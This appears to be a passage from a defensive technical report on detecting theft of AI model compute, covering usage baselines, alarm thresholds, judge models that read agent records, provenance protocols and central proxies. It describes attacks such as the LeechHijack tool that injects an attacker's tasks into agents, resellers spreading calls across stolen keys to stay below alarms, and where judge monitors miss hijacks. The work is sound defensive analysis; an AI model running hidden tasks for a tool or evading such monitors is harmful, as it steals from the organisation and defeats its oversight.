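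The same mechanism might be more useful with limits chosen for security. A calculator rarely needs an input longer than 100 characters, while a 300-token answer sent through that input would take about 1,200. A gateway could reject the longer input without analysing its content. This wouldn't work for a formatter, whose legitimate inputs can be as long as any stolen answer.

Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, describes Greenlight, an AWS service in preview since December 2026 that keeps agents within limits a company defines and the agents can't change. A company could test whether such limits catch unauthorised use by building a harmless tool that returns an unrelated question and checking whether the service stops the agent from sending back the answer.

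## Setting alarms on usage and cost

A thief who stays below every spending limit can carry on until someone notices. An organisation is unlikely to notice unless it logs its model calls and compares them with a baseline of its normal usage.

### What to record for each call

JetBrains, which makes software development tools, has an internal gateway that logs the time, agent, model, tokens and cost of its engineers' coding-agent calls. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied this log, which held 3.1 million calls by 406 engineers over about six weeks. It did not record what the calls were for, so the researchers couldn't separate useful work from waste. An organisation that is looking for theft needs more fields:

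| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Identity (key, service account or user) | Which baseline applies and whom to ask |
| Tool that returned a result or sent an MCP sampling request just before the call | Whether extra usage follows one tool |
| Task (one identifier for all calls that serve the same request) | What the whole run cost |
| Model and region | Whether this identity has used them before |
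| Input, cached and output tokens, counted separately | Which kind of usage has grown |
| Time | Bursts, regular intervals and unusual hours |
| Error, including refusals and throttling | Failed attempts before a theft, or a thief reaching a limit |
| Source address and client program | Whether someone is using a copied key elsewhere |

The client has to supply the tool and the task, because a provider's bill doesn't contain them.

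Counting input and output tokens separately matters because input makes up most of an agent's total. At JetBrains, the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. If a thief doubled the output of such a call, its total token count would rise by only about 0.25%.

A second log should cover administrative actions, such as switching on a model, creating a key, raising a quota or changing the logging. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes a threat-detection service that can flag when someone switches off model-call logs, as a possible attempt to avoid detection. The service receives its own stream of events, and neither the owner of the monitored account nor an intruder with the owner's permissions can change which events it contains.

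### Building the baseline

A single alarm threshold for all users doesn't work because their usage varies too much. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. A threshold set at the 90th percentile would flag about one engineer in ten in an ordinary period, yet a thief with the 10th-percentile engineer's key could raise that engineer's usage about 70-fold without triggering the alarm.

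Each person therefore needs a separate baseline. The engineer's identity accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly usage, although Agarwal and colleagues fitted their model and tested it on the same five weeks, so the figure is probably a little high. Team baselines are a poor substitute, since role, manager status and team together predicted a previously unseen engineer's usage worse than the company's weekly average did.

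A manager also can't dismiss an alarm by checking whether the engineer got more done. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to code) at JetBrains, usage at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times usage at the 10th. Other companies may see less variation, because JetBrains builds AI coding tools and some of its engineers may have been testing them.

Token use varies much less between repeats of the same job than between people. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that it varied by a factor of 1.34 when an agent reran an identical coding task. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), the largest of ten runs typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

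These results agree well if the 1.34 is a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. Ten runs would then span a factor of about 2.5 on average, and four runs a factor of 1.8. A reasonable starting point for an alarm on a repeated job is three standard deviations above the typical run, or 2.4 times its cost. All the loops that Lee and colleagues induced in Qwen-Code would have exceeded this threshold, since the smallest increased token use 5.5-fold. Some legitimate runs would exceed it too, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* also found runs of the same task that differed by a factor of 30.

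Even one trial run helps predict a new job's token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a single run costing 11 cents reduced the typical error in predicting a task's token use under other descriptions and settings from 161% to 36%.

A baseline also takes time to build. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes an alarm with a 30-day training period, a 14-day activation period and a 10-minute test window. Many organisations have little history to train on. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says now is an ideal time for hackers to slip in unnoticed because companies are only starting to find out how much AI they will use (LB.ua's *FT*, 2026, summarising a Financial Times story).

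Any theft already under way during the training period becomes part of the baseline. Before accepting the history, an administrator should check that every identity, source address and client program in it has a known owner. Later updates to the baseline should leave out any period under investigation, because otherwise a thief who increases usage gradually can raise the threshold too.

### Choosing a threshold

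A common rule is to set the alarm threshold three standard deviations above the mean. This suits a normal distribution, where only 0.135% of legitimate tasks would exceed the threshold, but agent costs are skewed. The invoice agent described earlier has log-normally distributed costs, with a median of 50 cents a task, a mean of 64 cents and a standard deviation of 50 cents. Its threshold would be $2.13, which 1.8% of legitimate tasks exceed. At 200 tasks a day, that would cause nearly four false alarms daily.

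The administrator can instead apply the same rule to the logarithms of the costs. The threshold is then $4, which a legitimate task exceeds about once every four days.

The number of false alarms also depends on the number of comparisons. A system that checks 400 identities every 10 minutes makes 57,600 comparisons a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.135% produces about 78 false alarms a day. Checking only daily totals would reduce that to about one every two days, but a fast theft could run for hours before the next check. Using both checks is better. A threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations on the 10-minute windows would give roughly one false alarm a day, and a lower threshold on daily totals can catch smaller increases.

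These rates hold only if honest usage follows the chosen distribution, but extreme runs are probably more common than a log-normal curve predicts. The administrator should therefore apply each proposed threshold to past logs and count how many alarms it would have raised. The right number of alarms depends on how many the staff can investigate.

### What the 2026 thefts looked like in the logs

Some thefts are large enough to exceed almost any threshold, but they are hard to catch in time. CrowdStrike recorded nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, equal to about two and a half days of coding-agent calls by all 406 JetBrains engineers. The attacker who supplied Jet Night averaged more than 1,000 calls a minute, so even an alarm with a 10-minute window would have allowed more than 10,000 calls before the window closed. Alarms for bursts should read the call log directly, because billing data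 can arrive hours later. A sudden run of throttling errors should also raise an alarm, because it means someone is trying to use more than the account allows.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one alert for request volumes that don't match a resource's past usage and another for large numbers of identical requests. The second could catch a crude attempt to run up a bill, but would probably miss someone reselling access, because their customers would send different requests.

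Before using a key heavily, a thief may send a tiny request to check that it works. Help Net Security reports that one group tested keys from public GitHub repositories with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. A request with 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens costs less than a hundredth of a cent on GPT-6.2 Sol, which is too little for any cost threshold to catch. The alarm has to be triggered by something unusual about the call itself, such as a key's first use from a new address.

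The security software company Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises a high-severity alert when a long-term key lists the available models and then calls one. Most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials and are already configured to call a specific model, so this sequence should be rare. A developer trying out the service for the first time could still trigger the alert.

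A reseller also has to know whether each stolen credential still works. According to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, the attacker CrowdStrike described sent small health-check requests to see whether the service was available. Such checks probably come at regular intervals and are nearly the same size, unlike a person's requests. An alarm can be set to detect many small calls at nearly equal intervals, especially if they continue at night. The organisation's own monitoring programs may produce the same pattern, so each should have its own identity, which the administrator can exempt.

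The attacker CrowdStrike described also used several models and regions. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes an alert for calls that differ from an identity's or account's past activity, for example because the model, source address or client program is new. Google Cloud has a similar alert for AI use from a new geographic location, and another for a dormant service account that becomes active in an AI service.

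An engineer's first call to a new model is weak evidence of unauthorised use by itself. One model that became available during the JetBrains study accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks, so an alarm for every engineer's first call to it could have given the security team too many alerts to handle. An administrator could announce approved models in advance and suppress that alarm for them. A new model combined with a new address would still deserve attention, as would any call to a region where the organisation doesn't operate.

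Administrative changes are rarer than model calls and easier to judge. In several of Mandiant's cases the intruder switched on an AI service, and Mandiant's advice to defenders begins with watching for such changes. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another Mandiant investigation, in which the intruder enabled Gemini Enterprise, created a service account with editing rights and requested a larger quota of graphics processors. Each step would have left a record that could trigger an alarm. Someone should investigate every such change in a project that has never used AI.

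Alarms can also cover failed attempts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* raises an alert when AWS refuses an identity's attempt to unlock a model. This can warn the organisation before the thief has run up any charges.

Per-account baselines don't work for the attacker who continually created and deleted service accounts, because an account that exists for an hour never acquires one. TechRadar reports that this attacker also watched the victim's billing pages to follow the financial effect. An organisation can raise an alarm when a new account calls a model within an hour of its creation, or when someone deletes an account that is less than a day old. Some build systems legitimately create short-lived accounts, so the rule needs an exception for the identities that run them. The log must keep an account's calls after the account is deleted.

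Someone also has to read the alerts. AWS gives both of its anomaly findings low severity by default, and Palo Alto Networks rates its alarm low or medium. A team that looks only at high-severity alerts would miss them all. The Palo Alto Networks alarm also has a deduplication period of five days, so the absence of a second alert doesn't mean the theft has stopped.

### Thefts spread over many keys

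A resale proxy can send each request under a different stolen key, so a reseller can keep most keys below their thresholds. An intruder who controls several identities within one organisation could also divide calls among them. Sysdig describes a theft of model access in which the intruder moved through 19 identities in the victim's AWS account.

Suppose an organisation has 25 keys, each of which normally spends $40 a day with a standard deviation of $20. The alarm for each key is set at $100, three standard deviations above its mean. A thief who takes $20 a day through every key steals $500 a day but raises each key's spending by only one standard deviation. If spending is normally distributed, each key sets off its alarm about once in 44 days. Across all 25 keys, an alarm goes off roughly every two days, compared with about once a month from honest use. But each alarm points to a single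 key that is only slightly over its limit, so staff may well dismiss it as chance.

The theft is much easier to detect in total spending. If the keys vary independently, their ups and downs partly cancel out, and the total is normally $1,000 a day with a standard deviation of only $100. The theft raises it by five standard deviations, so an alarm set at three would have about a 98% chance of going off on the first day. In general, the stolen amount grows in proportion to the number of keys, while the normal variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. The advantage is smaller in practice, because a deadline or a new model can raise usage on many keys at once.

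An organisation should therefore set thresholds for each project and for the whole account as well as for each key. It can also group calls by source address. If a reseller sends requests through one proxy, the same unfamiliar address will appear under several keys, perhaps belonging to unrelated departments. That is strong evidence of unauthorised use even if the amounts are small. A careful reseller can avoid this check by using several addresses.

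None of these totals helps if a reseller uses only a little capacity from each of many organisations. The misuse may then be visible only to the model provider, which can compare traffic across its customers. A victim would have to rely on signs that don't depend on volume, such as requests from a new address or client program.

### Detecting a slow drain

A compromised tool leaves even fewer traces, because the client makes the calls with its usual key, model and address. Amazon's alert for unusual token volumes fires only when the excess coincides with other unusual signals. This reduces false alarms, but the alert would probably miss a theft whose only trace is a few more tokens.

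Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens used by the LeechHijack attack would stand out. They ran each user task five times without the attack and calculated the interquartile range of token use, which contains the middle half of the runs. They then compared the tokens used by one task run for the attacker with the distance from the median to the top of that range. One such task fitted within that distance for every type of tool, and up to eight fitted in browser work.

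This test of concealment is strict. About a quarter of honest runs lie above the range, so no administrator would set an alarm as low as its upper edge, and a practical threshold would leave the thief more room. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the range, and the test covers one run at a time. An administrator can average many runs, which makes a small, steady increase easier to see.

The number of runs needed depends on how much usage normally varies. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. An alarm set z standard deviations above the normal mean reacts when the average has risen by zσ/√n. If the theft adds δ tokens to each run, setting δ = zσ/√n and solving for n gives

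n = (zσ/δ)²

For DeepSeek on the GAIA tasks, an extra task used 8,888 tokens on average and a normal run used 113,906. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of token use, so I assume σ = 60,000. With z = 3, detecting the increase in average use then takes about 410 runs. If the tool adds a task to only one run in ten, the average rises by a tenth as much and detection takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 41,000.

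The answer is sensitive to σ:

| Assumed σ | Runs needed if every run includes a theft | If one run in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 34,000 tokens | 130 | 13,000 |
| 60,000 tokens | 410 | 41,000 |
| 114,000 tokens | 1,480 | 148,000 |

The lowest σ is based on the factor of 1.34 for reruns of an identical task, applied to this mean. The highest sets the standard deviation equal to the mean, which was roughly true of running times in several of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Using a baseline for each kind of task instead of one for mixed work can therefore cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten.

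These numbers are optimistic. With 410 runs, the average has only an even chance of passing the threshold, and a 90% chance takes about 835. The formula also assumes that the administrator knows the normal mean exactly and that it doesn't change. The invoice agent produces 410 runs in about two days but needs almost seven months for 41,000. In that time, a new model or a longer prompt could easily change the average by more than the 0.8% that the theft adds.

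A thief who steals from fewer runs also gets more answers before the alarm goes off. Stealing from every run yields 410 answers over 410 runs, while stealing from one run in ten yields 4,100 answers over 41,000 runs. At about 2 cents per extra task on GPT-6.2 Sol, the first theft would cost the organisation about $8 and the second about $80. These sums alone hardly justify the search, but finding the theft would also expose a tool that could be used to steal something more valuable.

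An attack may not raise the total number of tokens used. Gemini's average on GAIA fell from 78,106 tokens without the attack to 71,965 with it. If that fall were a real effect, an alarm for increases would not detect the theft however many runs the organisation collected. An alarm that also reacted to decreases would need about 860 runs to detect it, again assuming a σ of 60,000.

The falls may be due to chance, however. With DeepSeek and research tools, the attack raised average usage by about 19,900 tokens on GAIA and lowered it by 7,400 on GPQA. The accuracy percentages for both comparisons are consistent with groups of 29 tasks. With a standard deviation of 60,000 tokens, two averages of 29 runs would typically differ by about 16,000 tokens even if the attack had no effect. Some averages in the paper also lie outside the range of the figures they appear to summarise, so the 8,888 figure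 may not be exact.

Counting the runs in which an agent calls the same tool twice could work much better than measuring total tokens. In LeechHijack, the agent usually has to call the tool a second time to deliver the stolen answer. Suppose an agent normally calls a formatter twice in 5% of its runs, and the tool steals from one run in ten. The share of runs with a second call would rise to about 15%, and the same kind of calculation shows that detecting the theft would take roughly 50 runs instead of 41,000. This works only if the log records the tool and the task. It would be much less useful for a browser or search tool, which agents often call many times in one run.

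### How well these alarms work

Very little published research measures how well anomaly detection works on model-usage logs. *LLM4Log* (2026) reviews studies that use language models to find anomalies in system logs, but those logs record how software behaves, so success on them doesn't show that a detector can recognise stolen tokens. Agarwal and colleagues measured how usage varies but didn't test an alarm. The descriptions of the AWS, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks alarms give no detection or false-alarm rates.

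An organisation can estimate its alarms' detection and false-alarm rates from its own records. It can copy a month of logs that it believes are clean and add simulated thefts of known size, such as a two-minute burst on one key, $20 a day on each of 25 keys, and one extra task in every tenth run. The share of these that trigger an alert is the detection rate for thefts of that kind, and the organisation can also measure the delay before each alert. Alerts on the original logs count as false alarms unless they turn out to be real thefts.

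## Reading agent records for work nobody asked for

An agent might spend 300 tokens checking its own summary or answering a stranger's exam question, and the usage log would look the same either way. Token counts measure how much work the model did, but not whether each step served the user's task. Someone has to read the agent's records to find that out. Few organisations have the staff to read thousands of records a day, so researchers have tested whether a second model, called a judge, can do it.

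### What code scanners found

Checking a tool's code before installing it may not spare an administrator from reading agent records. Zhang and colleagues ran two public scanners on their LeechHijack tools. MCP-scan gave one warning, about supposedly dangerous words in a calculator's description, but it was reacting to arithmetic symbols that had nothing to do with the theft. MCP-watch reported ten high-severity and three medium-severity problems in the altered tool and the same numbers in the clean original, so an administrator couldn't have used those counts to tell them apart.

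Newer scanners may do better, but they face the same difficulty because the altered code, like many legitimate tools, contacts a server and returns text. If the tool runs on its publisher's server, the administrator has no code to scan.

### What the record must contain

A judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply can't detect this kind of theft. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how such a judge can still appear to work. The test inserted one fault into each of 300 otherwise correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the reply unchanged.

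A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because the text it received was identical in both cases. When the same model was given the full record and had to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

Telling the judge to assess only the reply, while still giving it every step, also reduced the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs, from 100 percentage points to 69.

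To reveal unauthorised work, an agent's record needs to include the original request, the input and result of every tool call, and the model's intermediate output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, also lists retrieved documents, memory and messages between agents. Any of these could introduce a task that the user did not request.

The judge can work from only part of the record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The judge doesn't see tool results, which could contain instructions aimed at it, or the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. Including them also made the judge less accurate on one of Anthropic's test sets.

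A judge restricted in this way could still detect an exam answer in the input to a text formatter, but it couldn't determine whether the question came from the formatter or elsewhere. Whoever investigates the alarm therefore needs the stored tool results.

### How well a judge found stolen work

Zhang and colleagues gave complete agent records to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model, and tested two questions on it. The direct question was whether the record showed a probable backdoor attack through tool calls. The indirect question was whether the agent had departed from the user's task and used extra resources as a result. The model could answer only true or false.

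The records came from two agent programs. OpenManus is the simpler one, while OWL coordinates several agents and produces more complicated records.

| Agent program and model | Direct: hijacked runs caught | Direct: clean runs cleared | Indirect: hijacked runs caught | Indirect: clean runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus, Qwen | 96.08% | 95.10% | 100% | 6.86% |
| OpenManus, Gemini | 68.63% | 100% | 99.10% | 27.45% |
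| OWL, Qwen | 38.61% | 91.18% | 100% | 31.37% |
| OWL, Gemini | 39.60% | 94.12% | 100% | 10.78% |
| Average | 60.73% | 95.10% | 99.78% | 19.12% |

When asked the direct question, the judge missed about three in five hijacked OWL runs. Zhang and colleagues think the complicated history hid the signs of the attack. This is a serious weakness, because organisations most need an automatic reader for records that people find hard to follow.

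The indirect question caught nearly everything but also flagged four out of five clean runs. Some of these flags may be technically correct, since an honest agent often follows a dead end or repeats a search, which departs from the task and uses extra resources. It would probably be better to ask whether the agent had produced something of use only to someone else, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test a question like that.

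Most of the percentages are consistent with groups of about 102 runs. With groups of that size, the differences between the two programs are too large to be chance, but the false-alarm rates are less certain. The direct question had a false-alarm rate of 4.9% across all four groups, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 7%.

### Newer detectors

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic agent records in which every step has a label. Some contain a partial hijack, where the agent takes one or two steps for the attacker and then returns to the user's task, much as in LeechHijack. A simple statistical classifier that used surface features caught 88.0% of full hijacks but only 8.2% of partial ones. A language model that screened the data was also unreliable, because it mistook harmless content that resembled an attack for a real one.

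*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports that a small detector trained on these records did far better, catching 98.6% of partial hijacks and flagging 2.9% of the harmless look-alikes. The detector also marks the step where the attack entered, so an administrator would know which tool to examine.

These results may not carry over to stolen inference. One model generated all the records, none longer than 11 steps, and they contain patterns that a detector could exploit. DriftNet also checks whether an action targets someone outside the user's known contacts. That helps when an agent emails a file to a stranger, but in LeechHijack the agent sends the answer to a tool that the user installed.

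None of these 2026 tests repeats Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a newer judge, so 60.73% isn't necessarily the best that current models can do. An organisation can test its own judge on a mix of clean records and records from a harmless test tool like the one suggested for Greenlight. The judge's size may matter a great deal, since an 8-billion-parameter model in Mohammadi's test flagged all 100 clean runs.

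### Why most alarms are false

If an organisation reviews 10,000 runs and 100 of them (1%) are hijacked, then at the average rates in Zhang and colleagues' test, the direct question would flag about 61 hijacked runs and 485 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 11% of the flagged runs would be hijacked. The indirect question would flag all 100 hijacked runs and 8,007 clean ones, so 1.2% of the flagged runs would be hijacked, compared with 1% if runs were picked at random.

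*Agentic Security* (2026), which discusses the same problem in automated security testing, gives the general formula. If a share π of runs is hijacked, and the judge flags a share η of hijacked runs and φ of clean runs, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

When hijacking is rare, the false-alarm rate φ matters most. Zhang and colleagues' summary score, F1, hides this because it combines missed cases and false alarms. It averages 0.71 for each question, but the researchers tested about equal numbers of hijacked and clean runs, whereas a real deployment has far more clean ones.

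Small tests can mislead in the same way. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, 10,000 runs, 1% of them hijacked, would produce about 356 false alarms. To be confident that at least half the alarms are genuine when 1% of runs are hijacked, an organisation would need about 365 clean test runs without a false alarm and a judge that catches nearly every theft.

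### A cheap filter and a second look

A filter that takes little compute can reduce false alarms if it runs first and only the runs it flags go to the judge. For example, a program could flag every run in which the agent called the same tool twice. If this rule catches 90% of hijacked runs and flags 20% of clean ones, it passes 2,070 records to the judge, which applies the direct question to each.

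| Review of 10,000 runs | Records the judge reads | Hijacked runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 10,000 | 61 | 485 | 11% |
| Indirect question only | 10,000 | 100 | 8,007 | 1.2% |
| Rule, then direct question, with independent errors | 2,070 | 55 | 97 | 36% |
| Rule, then direct question, with fully shared errors | 2,070 | 61 | 485 | 11% |

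The third row multiplies the two sets of rates. This is valid only if the clean runs that the rule flags are no more likely than other clean runs to mislead the judge, and the hijacked runs it catches are no easier or harder for the judge to recognise. But the judge may also treat a repeated call as suspicious. In the extreme case in the last row, the rule flags every clean run that would mislead the judge, so the filter reduces the number of runs the judge reads but removes no false alarms.

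Anthropic's results show that a second check by the same model can remove most false alarms. *Agentic Security* is therefore too pessimistic in warning that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay, on the grounds that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The judge in Claude Code first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the text and reasons before deciding. The second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions.

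At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 actions were bad, using both looks would produce about 83 genuine alarms and 40 false ones. The first look alone would produce about 93 genuine alarms and 842 false ones. The second look probably helps because many of the first look's mistakes come from haste and deliberate caution, which reasoning can correct. The second look is unlikely to correct a misunderstanding that persists when the model reasons. The 52 cases also involved overeager agents, not stolen work, so the second look might not improve results as much for stolen work.

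Adding different judges helps less than their number suggests because their errors are correlated. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

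*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which is a reason to choose the second judge from another company. But it also found that accurate models share more errors, and Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence among frontier judges even when they came from different companies. Specialised decision models may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that they tend to err in the same places as language models. A check based on different evidence, such as a formatter's connections to an outside server, is less likely to share the judges' errors.

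### Comparing tools instead of runs

An administrator can also make a weak judge more useful by counting its alarms for each tool. Suppose all 100 hijacked runs came from one tool, which the agents used in 1,000 of the 10,000 runs. Asked the direct question, the judge would flag about 105 of that tool's runs. It would flag about 49 for a clean tool with the same use, with a standard deviation of about seven if errors on different runs are independent. The compromised tool would therefore stand out. About 58% of its alarms would be genuine, so a person who read ten of the flagged records would probably find several thefts.

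Some uncompromised tools may trigger more false alarms than others because their results are unusual or their tasks are complicated. It is therefore fairest to compare a tool with another that does the same job, or with an earlier version that the organisation trusts.

### What review costs

If each record has 20,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol can read one for 4 cents. Reading all 10,000 records would cost $400, and reading only the 2,070 that pass the filter would cost $83. The 100 stolen answers would have cost the organisation about $2, so the review makes sense only because a tool that steals answers could also steal files.

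*StepShield* (2026) reports a lower cost of $0.0003 per step judged by a model, using the older and cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. Fixed rules settled 74.2% of steps without a model, which cut the cost by about three quarters. The saving barely changed when the share of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%.

Having people check alarms costs much more than running the judge. If someone earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each alarm, checking the 546 alarms from the direct question costs $5,460. The filtered review produces 152 alarms if errors are independent, and checking those costs $1,520. A better judge is therefore worth paying for if it noticeably reduces false alarms.

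Having the same model read a record again is particularly cheap, because the provider can reuse the cached record. On Sol, re-reading 20,000 cached tokens costs 0.2 cents, plus the cost of the output. A different model's errors are more likely to be independent of the first model's, but using one costs more because it has to read the whole record without the cache.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

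A record complete enough to review is also a second copy of whatever the user and the tools put into the conversation, which may include customer files, personnel matters and credentials. DriftNet also needs the user's contact list. If the judge belongs to another company, that company receives the material too, so the most independent judge may be the worst choice for confidential work.

An organisation that runs the judge on its own hardware does not have to send records elsewhere. Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter judge on a single workstation, but support-desk records are shorter and simpler than those of many agents.

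The organisation can also limit how long it keeps the text. It could review each run within a few days, then delete the text of unflagged runs and keep only the verdict, the date and the names of the tools. That is enough to compare alarm rates between tools over several months, but nobody can re-read an old run when a new kind of theft becomes known. The organisation needs to keep flagged records until someone has investigated them, and to restrict access to the investigators.

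Employees should know that a model or a colleague may read their prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of harmful actions in Claude Code that used a model to re-grade flagged sessions, drawn only from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. An employer may not be able to make review optional, because an employee who was misusing the model could decline. It can still exclude especially sensitive projects from review and keep unfamiliar tools out of those projects.

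### Tracing each computation to its origin

Zhang and colleagues call for computational provenance, a record of where each piece of the model's work came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes between links the software records as the agent runs, links a person or model infers afterwards, and links the agent itself reports. The agent's own account is weak evidence of theft, because a hijacked agent may treat the unauthorised task as part of its job.

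*Agent libOS* (2026) takes the first approach, recording the chain from each model call to the tools, permissions and outside effects that followed. Such a chain could show that the agent answered a question after reading a formatter's result, but the system does not determine whether the result caused the answer.

*AttriGuard* (2026) tries to establish what caused an agent's action. It runs a shadow copy of the agent in which instructions in tool results have less influence, then compares the two agents' actions. If only the original agent sends an exam answer to the formatter, the formatter's earlier result probably caused it. The comparison requires extra model calls. AttriGuard treats anything the shadow agent also does as safe, so it misses the theft if the stolen task still leads the shadow agent to take the same action.

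Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, trace calls through the billing system instead. Their protocol, TokenProv, works as follows:

1. The user signs an authorisation that lists the permitted models and limits tokens, retries and spending.
2. The agent program, any broker that forwards its calls and the model provider sign a record each time they hand over a call.
3. An auditor matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt, checks it against the authorisation and recalculates the bill.

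This protocol can expose a broker that charges twice for one call or sends it to a cheaper model than the one billed. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, and the protocol added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. But a customer can't adopt it without the provider's participation, and the participants have to retain private prompts and outputs for the audit.

TokenProv would not stop LeechHijack, because the stolen work happens inside a task the user has authorised and the provider bills it correctly. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow can pass their audit and still contain redundant calls.

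However, a judge's work could be easier if the log shows which tool result came just before each model call. The judge can then read the user's request, that result and the model's next output instead of the whole record. An extract of 3,000 tokens would cost 0.6 cents on Sol instead of 4 cents. Shorter extracts might also help with programs like OWL, where a judge can easily miss the evidence of theft in a long history. The extract has to include enough of the agent's plan to explain legitimate detours, or the judge will flag those as well.

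## Routing all model calls through a central proxy and knowing what it misses

Routing every model call through a central proxy makes budgets, usage logs and agent records easier to manage. It makes all unauthorised use visible only if every call passes through the proxy, no attacker controls it, its records identify the real requester, and a person or system can tell wanted work from unwanted work.

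### How a proxy handles a call

A client behind a proxy doesn't need a provider key. It has a proxy key, which works only at the proxy, and the proxy keeps the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. A typical call works as follows:

1. The client sends its prompt to the proxy with its proxy key.
2. The proxy looks up which user or team the key belongs to, which models it may call and how much of its budget is left.
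3. If the key is invalid, the model is off limits or the budget is empty, the proxy returns an error and the provider never receives the call.
4. Otherwise, the proxy attaches a provider key and forwards the prompt.
5. When the answer arrives, the proxy reads the token counts, calculates the cost from a price list and adds it to the client's spending.
6. The proxy records the call and returns the answer to the client.

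An administrator can cut off one client by deleting its proxy key, and the other clients keep working.

Most of the public evidence about proxies concerns LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs one format for calling more than 100 models. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month.

Large organisations run several copies of a proxy, and all of them have to share an up-to-date count of each client's spending. LiteLLM's *v1.84.0* release notes list more accurate budgets across copies as a headline change, which suggests that earlier counts could drift. At the rate of the Jet Night theft, a count that lagged by one minute would let through about $2,000 of calls after the budget ran out.

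### The case for a proxy

A proxy reduces the number of places where a thief can steal a provider key. If 400 developers each use three providers directly, there may be 1,200 provider keys on their machines. With a proxy, there can be three, all on one service. Malware on a laptop can still copy the developer's proxy key, but that key is limited to that developer's budget and works only at the organisation's proxy. If the proxy accepts connections only from the organisation's network, the thief also needs a way into that network.

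A proxy also applies the same rules to every provider. The organisation can set a daily budget for each developer even if a provider offers only monthly limits, and it gets a single log in one format, as JetBrains did.

A gateway can also switch to another provider when one returns errors, which is why Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* still recommends gateways after LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026. Anthropic had four incidents of elevated errors in under two days in October 2026. Brightwave, whose agents process billions of tokens a day, reports that its service has stayed steady while providers' status pages showed outages.

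The proxy provides these benefits even if it misses some thefts. But an organisation could mistake a proxy log with no suspicious calls for proof that nobody is stealing from it.

### Calls that never reach the proxy

When an intruder switches on an AI service in the victim's cloud account, as in several of Mandiant's cases, the calls bypass the proxy and go straight to the cloud provider. The proxy's log could look normal on a day when the cloud bill rose by $100,000. The same is true if a thief copies a provider key and uses it from another machine.

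Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes a malicious release of LiteLLM in October that stole cloud credentials from the machines that installed it. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that, about four and a half hours later, the attacker began testing AWS credentials taken from build servers and cluster machines to see whether they could reach models on Bedrock. A victim's proxy would have had no record of these tests, even though the malware had arrived in the proxy's own software.

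Some legitimate calls bypass the proxy too. A coding assistant that runs on a subscription may send its calls directly to the vendor, and a tool with a built-in key calls the provider its developer uses. MCP sampling in VS Code can draw on the user's Copilot subscription. An organisation has to list these exceptions to tell them apart from theft.

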